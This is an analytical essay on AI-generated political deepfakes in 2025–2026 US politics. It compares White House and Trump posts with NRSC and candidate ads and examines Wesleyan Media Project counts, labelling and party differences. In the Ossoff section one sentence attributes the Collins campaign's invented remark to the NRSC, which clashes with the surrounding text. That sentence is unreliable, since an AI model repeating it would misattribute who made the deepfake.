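The official accounts mostly posted flattery and cartoons. In May 2025, less than two weeks after Pope Francis died, both Trump's account and the White House's X account posted a picture of Trump as pope. Trump said he had nothing to do with making it and that "somebody did it in fun". When a reporter asked about the use of an official account, he shrugged. After Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised financial support for Argentina, another official post showed her crying and dressed as Eva Perón.

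On 1 October, the White House showed both fabricated videos of Jeffries on the screens in its press briefing room. Samuels (2025) recorded in *Pool Reports of October 1, 2025* that they began playing on a loop at about 4:15 pm. The sound stopped after about 40 minutes, but the pictures were still running when he filed his last report at 6:04 pm. Earlier that day, the same screens had shown real statements by Democrats about past shutdowns.

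The official White House account posted its own crown picture on the evening of the jet video. Michigan Public reported that it showed Trump and Vance wearing crowns beside a fake image of the Democratic leaders, again in sombreros. The picture was milder than the jet video, which was Trump's own post, though it is often remembered as a White House production.

In January 2026, the White House posted an altered photograph of the arrest of Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, that showed her crying. Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, had already posted the original. *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’* (Huamani, 2026) described the edit as realistic. Kaelan Dorr, the deputy communications director, answered critics with “the memes will continue”, a line the White House account had already used in July 2025.

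David Rand, an information scientist at Cornell, thought that calling the picture a meme was an attempt to pass it off as a joke, though a photograph of a woman crying during an arrest contains no obvious joke. Even Zach Henry, a Republican consultant who generally praised the White House's social media team, expected that some grandparents wouldn't recognize the meme and would ask their families about it because the picture looks real. He saw a fierce reaction as a bonus because it helps a post spread.

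### Comparison with the NRSC's ads

Trump's September video and the NRSC's October ad appeared 18 days apart, and both show a fake Schumer talking about the same shutdown. In the NRSC's ad, he speaks a sentence that the real Schumer had said to reporters, while in Trump's video he makes an invented confession that matches a Republican talking point. PolitiFact had rated the underlying claim about immigrants' health care false.

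That difference favours the NRSC, but it shrank in March 2026, when the committee wrote six remarks of its own for its deepfake of Talarico. "So true" is a much smaller invention than "nobody likes Democrats anymore", and much easier to believe.

Neither Schumer nor Talarico agreed to the AI videos of them. The Trump administration did allow Fannie Mae, the mortgage company, to use a clone of Trump's voice in an ad, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Consultants Reckon With the Rise of the ‘Deep-Not-So-Fake’*. Nicolas Magalhaes, a Democratic video producer, said on a panel at the Reed Awards, an event for political consultants, that the Schumer ad was particularly troubling because it used Schumer's voice and likeness without permission. He added that campaigns have always remixed their opponents' recordings, but "at least they actually spoke those words". Schumer did say the words in the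 ad, though not on camera, so the complaint is really about who controls the performance, and it also applies to Trump's video.

The president's videos were usually less realistic than the committee's, and so less deceptive. NPR judged the earlier Republican fakes of Schumer easy to spot, unlike the committee's. A copy of Trump's video cropped to show only Schumer would lose its most obvious sign of fakery, though viewers might still doubt that a party leader would say everyone hated his party. The NRSC's video had far fewer views, about 1.7 million by the committee's own count, but it could have fooled a larger share of its audience.

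The Levy Armstrong picture is an exception to this pattern and the closest match to the committee's method. Someone changed her face in a picture of her real arrest, much as the NRSC paired a real sentence with a fake grin. In both cases, the real material makes the fake expression more convincing as a sign of how the person felt.

The NRSC was more careful about labelling than Trump, whose example it is supposed to have followed. Its Schumer and Talarico videos carried at least a faint AI notice. The watermark on the jet video names an account, which helps only viewers who already know what that account makes. Trump gave the Gaza video no caption, and NBC News added its own AI notice to the still it published. Ramesh Srinivasan, a professor at UCLA, told Huamani that such posts give other people in power permission to share "unlabeled synthetic content".

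During the shutdown, the White House and the NRSC both wanted voters to blame Schumer, but their purposes otherwise differed a good deal. Most of Trump's AI posts were about Trump, and Weigel observed that he often shared AI images "in a political vacuum", as replies or reposts tied to no particular contest. The NRSC makes its ads to win particular Senate seats. Its infomercial about estrogen kits might turn voters against Janet Mills, which a picture of Trump as a Jedi would not do.

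The NRSC and the White House differ most in what the public expects of them. Voters expect a campaign committee to attack its opponents, and donors pay it to. Voters have more reason to expect accuracy from the government, which issues storm warnings and arrest records. Michael Spikes, who researches news literacy at Northwestern University, told Huamani that government "should be a place where you can trust the information". By this standard, the White House's altered arrest photograph was worse than anything the NRSC had published, because the public relies on officials to report what happens in an arrest.

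Unlike the NRSC, the White House also faces a question about using public money for partisan messages. During the shutdown, a group of senators argued that partisan messages on agency websites broke a ban on spending federal funds on propaganda, according to *U.S. Senators Call for Removal of Political Propaganda*, from Senator Reed's office. They objected to items such as a red banner on the housing department's site, not to AI videos, but critics could make a similar objection to a partisan deepfake looping in the briefing room.

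The NRSC defended the Schumer ad as true, because he had said the words, while the White House defended Trump's videos as jokes, and the two defences are hard to reconcile. Katherine Ognyanova, a communication professor at Rutgers, told Tuquero that the videos "make a splash" and that Trump can then call them parody if anyone asks. The joke defence works for the jet, because everyone knows that Trump didn't fly it, but not for the tears, because they are funny only to people who know they are fake.

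### Whether the White House set the tone

Axios reported in April 2026 that the White House's digital team "sets the tone" for Republicans' aggressive use of AI. Reuters wrote in March that Republicans were "following the lead" of Trump's White House. Both descriptions are plausible, but neither article quotes anyone at the NRSC saying so.

The best direct evidence of the White House's influence comes from Mike Collins, whose Senate campaign in Georgia published a deepfake of Jon Ossoff in November 2025. Collins defended it by saying, "Our team is doing it just like the White House." His campaign also cited the NRSC's videos as precedent, according to AccessWDUN's *Rep. Collins unveils AI ad criticizing Sen. Ossoff over government shutdown*. A politician under criticism has an obvious reason to point to somebody more powerful, so the remark may be more an excuse than an account of where the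 idea came from. Still, Collins could use that excuse only because the White House had already shared such videos. Ted Cruz may also have been imitating Trump. Two days after Trump's first sombrero video, Cruz posted one with sombreros on all 44 Senate Democrats who had voted against the funding bill.

There is no comparable evidence for the NRSC. Joanna Rodriguez, its communications director, has said the committee uses AI because it lowers costs, speeds up work and is "not going anywhere". She hasn't cited the president's videos as a model, but she might not say so if the committee were copying him. The production methods don't suggest a link either. Trump's account often shared videos that supporters had made for fun, while the committee made or commissioned ads for specific races and put its logo on them.

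Timing does little to support the claim that Trump's AI videos inspired the NRSC's ads. The NRSC's first known AI ad, the September 2025 music video that NOTUS mentioned, doesn't sound much like a deepfake of an opponent. If it came out before September 29, Trump's fake Schumer video can't have inspired it. The jet video can't have inspired the NRSC's Schumer ad, which came out a day earlier. Trump's AI posts had surged from May, before the NRSC's ads, which is consistent with influence. But Google also released Veo 3 in May, and better tools would have encouraged both Trump's supporters and the NRSC's staff. Republican committees also didn't need a president's example to use AI, since the RNC had made its AI ad about Biden in 2023, when Trump was out of office.

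A weaker claim, that the NRSC would have adopted AI anyway but the White House made using it less embarrassing, is easier to believe. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* suggests that Trump's fondness for AI gave Republicans "something of a permission structure", though it admits that nobody can know for sure. The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us* says that candidates may be less cautious if the president sets the tone. By 17 October, a Republican who wanted to condemn a fake Schumer with a small AI label would first have had to explain why the unlabelled one Trump shared was acceptable.

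Scott's reaction to the Obama clip shows that this permission had limits, at least for racism. He did not mention AI in the remarks WYSU quoted. Five weeks later, the committee he chairs released the Talarico ad.

### Doubt about real footage

Hany Farid warned about the Schumer ad that leaders who post fakes give people reason to doubt their real footage. That warning applies at least as much to a president. Six weeks before the ad, Trump had dismissed real footage as fake.

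On 1 September 2025, somebody posted a video of what looked like a bag of rubbish coming out of a White House window. A White House official told *Time* that it showed a contractor doing regular maintenance. Trump nonetheless told reporters the next day that it was "probably AI-generated" (Smith, 2025). He then said, "If something happens really bad, just blame AI." The incident was minor, but a politician could dismiss real footage of a bribe or a beating in the same way.

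Farid had a slightly different concern, about officials who want people to believe them. Levy Armstrong's arrest shows how they could lose the public's trust. Noem's account and the White House's account published two versions of the same moment, and the one showing Levy Armstrong in tears was fake. Anyone who saw only that version would have been misled, and anyone who saw both would have good reason to check the next arrest photograph from either account. If the government later needs the public to accept a genuine picture of a violent arrest, its critics can point to this one.

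No one knows how much these posts have reduced trust. Farid's warning was a prediction, and the experts who spoke to Huamani expressed worries but gave no measurements. Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment does show that this effect can happen, because a deepfake warning made people less willing to rely on a genuine video. But people may doubt selectively. Trump's supporters could dismiss the rubbish video and still accept the next official arrest photograph, while his opponents believe the video and doubt the photograph.

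Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks AI videos online, thinks most viewers can't tell what is fake. He told Huamani that a partial remedy would be to record each file's origin in its metadata, using a system an industry coalition has already developed. He did not expect wide adoption for at least another year. Such a record could help the White House prove that a photograph was real, if people still trusted the White House enough to check the record.

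## How unequally the two parties use deepfakes

In October 2025 Politico observed that the two parties were using deepfakes unequally. NOTUS wrote that month, after the Schumer ad, that Republicans had been "the most willing to push boundaries" with AI in political ads, though Democrats might yet start to dabble. Reuters (2026) reviewed public ads the following March and found Republicans using the technology more often. But Susan Collins told NOTUS that AI in campaigns was "widespread on both sides of the aisle".

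Collins may well have been right too, because she was talking about AI in general, which includes drafting fundraising emails with a chatbot as well as faking an opponent's confession. The size of the gap between the parties depends a lot on which of these uses one counts.

### What to count

Democrats may be ahead across all campaign uses of AI, at least in investment. Higher Ground Labs, a progressive venture fund, has put $50 million into campaign technology since 2017, with a significant focus on AI, according to Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* (2025). Startup Caucus, a Republican counterpart, has announced one $50,000 investment since 2022.

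In a 2026 survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, 83 percent of political professionals used AI tools at work at least once a week, up from 59 percent a year earlier. Greenwood (2026) reported in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* that more Republicans than Democrats used the tools daily. The NRSC uses AI to analyse data and look for new small donors, according to Axios, but voters would not notice these uses.

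Republicans have run far more ads with AI-generated pictures or sound than Democrats have, but that count gives AI footage of an empty factory the same weight as a fake confession. It also includes deepfakes that Republicans aimed at each other. Both sides used AI heavily in the 2026 Republican primary for Kentucky's fourth congressional district. According to Axios, one ad showed the incumbent, Thomas Massie, holding hands and checking into a hotel with the Democratic representatives Ilhan Omar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

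The NRSC made deepfakes of Schumer, Talarico and Platner, and reporters covering them have not pointed to an equivalent from its Democratic counterpart, the DSCC. In October 2025, NOTUS asked the DSCC whether it would use AI in its advertising or other materials that cycle, and got no response. The DSCC could have claimed credit for abstaining, so it may have stayed quiet to keep its options open.

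The comparison also depends on whether one counts ads or spending. The NRSC's Schumer video counts as one ad but adds nothing to a spending total. Trump's fake Schumer video wasn't an ad, so a count of ads would leave it out no matter how many people watched it. Spending totals mostly omit the videos that people were arguing about in October 2025.

### Democrats who used AI

Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, is the best counterexample to the idea that only one party uses deepfakes. He has posted several AI images of political opponents or himself as a running parody of Trump's social media style, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The magazine thought this contradicted the spirit of a law Newsom signed in 2024, which required platforms to remove deceptive, digitally altered content during elections. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2025) made a similar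 complaint about an AI picture of the singer Kid Rock.

Newsom's posts are more like Trump's posts than the NRSC's ads. They cost nothing to publish, aren't part of any Senate race, and work as parody only if people see that they are fake. They still show that a leading Democrat was willing to make AI images of opponents repeatedly and under his own name.

Andrew Cuomo is harder to classify by party. The former Democratic governor of New York lost the party's 2025 primary for mayor of New York City and stayed in the race as an independent. He put out an AI-generated video of himself, which is technically a deepfake, though he approved it. CJR worried that politicians who do this make it easier for technology companies to justify weaker protections for everybody else. Cuomo's campaign also posted, and soon deleted, an AI video in which fictional criminals support Zohran Mamdani, the Democratic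 nominee. A count by party label would put both videos under independents, although Cuomo had spent his career as a Democrat.

Other examples come from Democratic primaries. Josh Gottheimer, running for governor of New Jersey in 2025, aired a television ad showing him shirtless in a boxing ring with Trump. According to Axios, Jasmine Crockett used AI "to some extent" in the Texas Senate primaries, as did the Republicans John Cornyn and Ken Paxton.

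City & State (2025) used AI detection tools to check images posted by two New York Democrats, Mayor Eric Adams and Jenifer Rajkumar. The tools more often classified Adams's image as AI-generated and Rajkumar's as not. But two academics said that no current tool can reliably analyse cartoons, because developers train most of them on photorealistic pictures. Nobody can therefore count either party's AI cartoons with much confidence.

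Most of these examples are jokes, cartoons or self-portraits. None shows a lifelike opponent talking to the camera for over a minute, as the NRSC's Talarico deepfake did. Shortly before the 2026 election, Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026) reported that Democrats had largely avoided fabricated attack videos. "Largely" seems accurate, and it is more accurate to say that Republicans make most of the realistic deepfakes of opponents than to say that only Republicans use AI.

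### Mike Collins's deepfake of Jon Ossoff

The clearest case from a candidate's own campaign came on 10 November 2025, 24 days after the Schumer ad. Mike Collins, a Republican congressman from Georgia running for Ossoff's Senate seat, released a video in which a deepfake of Ossoff tells voters he voted to keep the government shut down. The deepfake adds that people who depend on SNAP, the federal food aid programme, aren't at his fundraisers in New York or California.

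AccessWDUN quoted a statement about the shutdown that the real Ossoff had issued the day before. In it, he warned that insurance premiums would double for 1.4 million Georgians and accused the president of withholding SNAP benefits. The Collins campaign's deepfake showed him shrugging off people who had lost that food aid.

A conventional ad could have fairly attacked Ossoff for voting against the funding bills or over his out-of-state donors. But the NRSC invented the remark in which he confesses contempt for SNAP recipients, so the "own words" defence it used for Schumer does not apply.

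The campaign didn't try that defence. It told AccessWDUN that it would be "at the forefront embracing new tactics" to get past "lopsided legacy media coverage", and pointed out that the NRSC and the White House had made AI videos too. The NRSC had justified its Schumer video on the grounds that the quotation was accurate, but less than a month later a Republican candidate was citing the NRSC as a precedent for a video with an invented script.

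### The 2026 counts

The best figures on AI ads come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a group of political scientists who track election advertising. They identified AI ads through labels, news reports and AI visuals, and took spending estimates from the tracking firm AdImpact. The count covers broadcast television, streaming and digital ads. The project published its first results in May, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), and updated them in September, in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). A third count, through 11 October, was published with *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), and Greenwood reported how that count split by party and label.

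| Published | AI ads found | Spending | Republican share of ads | Democratic share of ads | Ads with an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% | 48% |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 31% |
| 15 October 2026 | 220 | Over $137 million | 81% | 12% | 27% |

The remaining ads came from independents and from groups without a clear party leaning. For the whole 2024 election cycle, the project had found less than $50,000 of spending on AI ads.

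Both parties used more AI as the year went on. The percentages imply that Democratic AI ads rose from about 6 in May to about 26 in October, and Republican ones from about 23 to about 178. NOTUS was therefore right that Democrats might start to dabble, and Politico's observation was also correct, at least for AI ads in general.

Republicans had an even larger share of the money spent on AI ads, 88 percent by October according to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms* (2026). Their higher spending on ads overall explains only a little of the gap. In the two weeks to 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project found $267 million of advertising for Republicans in Senate races and $196 million for Democrats, a 58 percent Republican share. If both parties had used AI at the same rate, the Republican share of AI ad spending should have been roughly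 the same.

After the election, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, cited a later total from Tuquero at Poynter and wrote that 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. That percentage probably refers to spending rather than the number of ads. In October, about 42 of the 220 ads came from Democrats and others. Even if these groups had made no more ads, the total would have had to reach 420 within about three weeks for the Republican share to be 90 percent, while spending grew by only a little over a third. It is much more plausible that the Republican share of spending rose from 88 to 90 percent.

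The project's method might exaggerate the gap. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, said in May that the researchers catch obvious deepfakes but "miss less obvious uses of AI". If Democrats prefer the less obvious uses, such as a generated skyline behind a real candidate, the researchers will have missed more of their ads. But they would have had to miss about 150 Democratic ads, and no Republican ones, for the two parties' totals to be equal.

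Press coverage could also have skewed the list, since reporters write about outrageous ads. In May the project relied heavily on news reports and labels because its own coders had only just started. The Republican share then rose once the coders were checking ads themselves, though one would expect it to fall if press coverage had created the gap. The change from primaries to general election campaigns may also have affected the share.

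A more serious limitation is that the project counts ads "generated or enhanced" with AI, so 81 percent isn't the Republican share of deepfakes. Some of the ads certainly are deepfakes, such as one Franz mentioned from the race for governor of Maine, in which Barack Obama pats a Republican candidate on the back as the candidate holds a pile of cash. Another Republican presumably paid for it, since Obama's approval would be unlikely to hurt a candidate with Democrats. The New York Times, as quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), found that AI had let Republicans show opponents alongside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton. The Republican share of deepfakes may well be higher than 81 percent, since Democrats made so few fabricated attack videos, but nobody has published that figure.

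### Labels in the 2026 ads

The share of ads with an AI label fell from nearly half in May to about a quarter in October. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, put the unlabelled share at more than 70 percent. Two of the project's directors, Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blamed differences between state laws. Some of the drop may reflect better detection, since the researchers built an early list partly by searching for labels, so it was bound to contain many labelled ads.

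Republicans must have paid for most of the unlabelled AI ads. In October, 73 percent of the ads had no label, and only 19 percent of all ads came from anyone other than Republicans. Even if all of those lacked a label, unlabelled Republican ads would still make up 54 percent of the total, or two-thirds of all Republican AI ads. These figures don't show how often Democrats labelled their ads, because they paid for so few that they could have labelled all of them or none.

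By this standard the NRSC's Schumer and Talarico videos were better than most, because they at least had labels. They also depended less on spending than the ads in the count. In September the unlabelled ads made up 69 percent of the list but 78 percent of the spending, so campaigns spent more on the average unlabelled ad than on the average labelled one.

### Why Republicans use more AI

On 6 October 2025, eleven days before the Schumer ad, security researcher Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders predicted in Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* that one side would do most of the AI campaigning in 2026. They attributed this to political dynamics more than ideology. Trump's White House had embraced AI, and Democrats, being out of power, were mostly reacting to what the administration did.

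Republicans most often give cost as their reason for using AI. Cost explains why campaigns use AI at all, but it doesn't explain well why Republicans use it more than Democrats. The software costs the same for everyone, and Democrats had less money, both in the party committees' accounts at the end of 2025 and in Senate advertising a year later. If saving money were the main motive, Democrats should have made more AI ads than Republicans.

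Another possibility is that Democratic voters dislike AI imagery more than Republican voters do. Schneier and Sanders cite a June 2025 Pew poll that found Democrats and Republicans almost equally concerned about the growing use of AI. But the poll question was about AI in general, and someone who worries about AI taking jobs can still enjoy AI-generated videos.

A more relevant poll, conducted by the consultants' association's foundation and reported by Greenwood in October 2026, found that 95 percent of likely voters considered it unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. That leaves little room for a difference between the parties' voters. Even if the other 5 percent were all Republicans, and Republicans made up only 40 percent of likely voters, about seven in eight Republicans would still have called such videos unacceptable.

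People don't always vote on what they tell pollsters they find unacceptable, though, and the parties may judge the risk of a backlash differently. A November 2025 study described by PolitiFact found that campaigns were wary of generative AI because they feared a backlash from the press and the public. Some operatives gave Axios a similar warning about deepfakes the following April. The NRSC had already learned from the Schumer video that a backlash can bring a large audience, so it had some reason to think the risk was small. Republican consultants were more used to working with AI and may have been more willing to take that risk.

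Democrats also had more to lose from looking hypocritical. In 2026 New York Democrats asked election officials to investigate a Republican candidate for governor over an AI ad, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026). A party that files such complaints invites criticism like that directed at Newsom if it then publishes a deepfake of its own.

This explanation has weaknesses. Newsom kept posting, and Republicans also risked looking hypocritical. Josh Hawley and Susan Collins had co-sponsored the Senate bill against deceptive AI ads, yet the NRSC used AI to help Collins. No Democratic strategist is on record as having dropped a deepfake for fear of looking hypocritical, although few would tell a reporter that.

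The idea that Republicans are imitating Trump fits the timing best. Spending on AI ads grew from a tiny amount in 2024 to a huge one in 2026. The tools improved for both parties over that period, but only Republicans had a president who posted AI videos. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told PolitiFact that Trump's use of AI imagery was "a really normalizing force".

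But Trump can't be the whole explanation, because Republicans were already making AI ads in 2023. His example also influenced at least one Democrat, Newsom, who imitated him as a joke. Most likely, some Republicans were more willing to try AI from the start, and Trump then lowered the political risk of using it much more for Republicans than for Democrats. This is an inference from timing and a few quotations, and nobody has tested it.

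### The disagreement among Democrats

After the Schumer ad, NOTUS asked Democratic senators whether their party should respond in kind. Ruben Gallego of Arizona said Democrats had to match Republicans' tactics and should "absolutely" use AI if Republicans did.

Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts and Andy Kim of New Jersey opposed AI-generated attack ads. Warren objected to putting words in people's mouths. She said AI "is creating something that does not exist" and that politics was in trouble if it went that way. Kim feared that AI ads could lead politics "down a dark path" and wanted Democrats to be clear "from the outset" that such attacks were wrong.

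Gallego's position is attractive because a party that gives up a cheap and effective tactic while its opponents keep using it gains nothing unless voters reward it. The threat of retaliation might also restrain the other side, but only if that side minds being deepfaked, and the NRSC had shown little sign of worrying about deepfakes as such. A Democratic deepfake of Tim Scott would also have given the committee a ready answer to every later complaint.

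Warren and Kim's position depends more on the voters. Tech Times UK described Democrats as betting that concern about fabricated content would make AI a liability for candidates who use it. That looks like a good bet, since 95 percent of likely voters oppose fake statements. However, voters will resent a video for being fake only if they know it is. A clumsy deepfake may well cause a backlash, but a very good one persuades people who won't learn it is fake unless the target spends time and money telling them.

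The senators may have disagreed less than they seemed to. Gallego endorsed using AI, but NOTUS did not report him endorsing fake speech. Warren's first objection was to fake speech, which would allow an ad like Gottheimer's boxing match, though her second remark would seem to rule out any invented scene. By October 2026, the Wesleyan researchers had found about two dozen Democratic AI ads, which suggests that some campaigns had decided to use AI without waiting for the party to agree.
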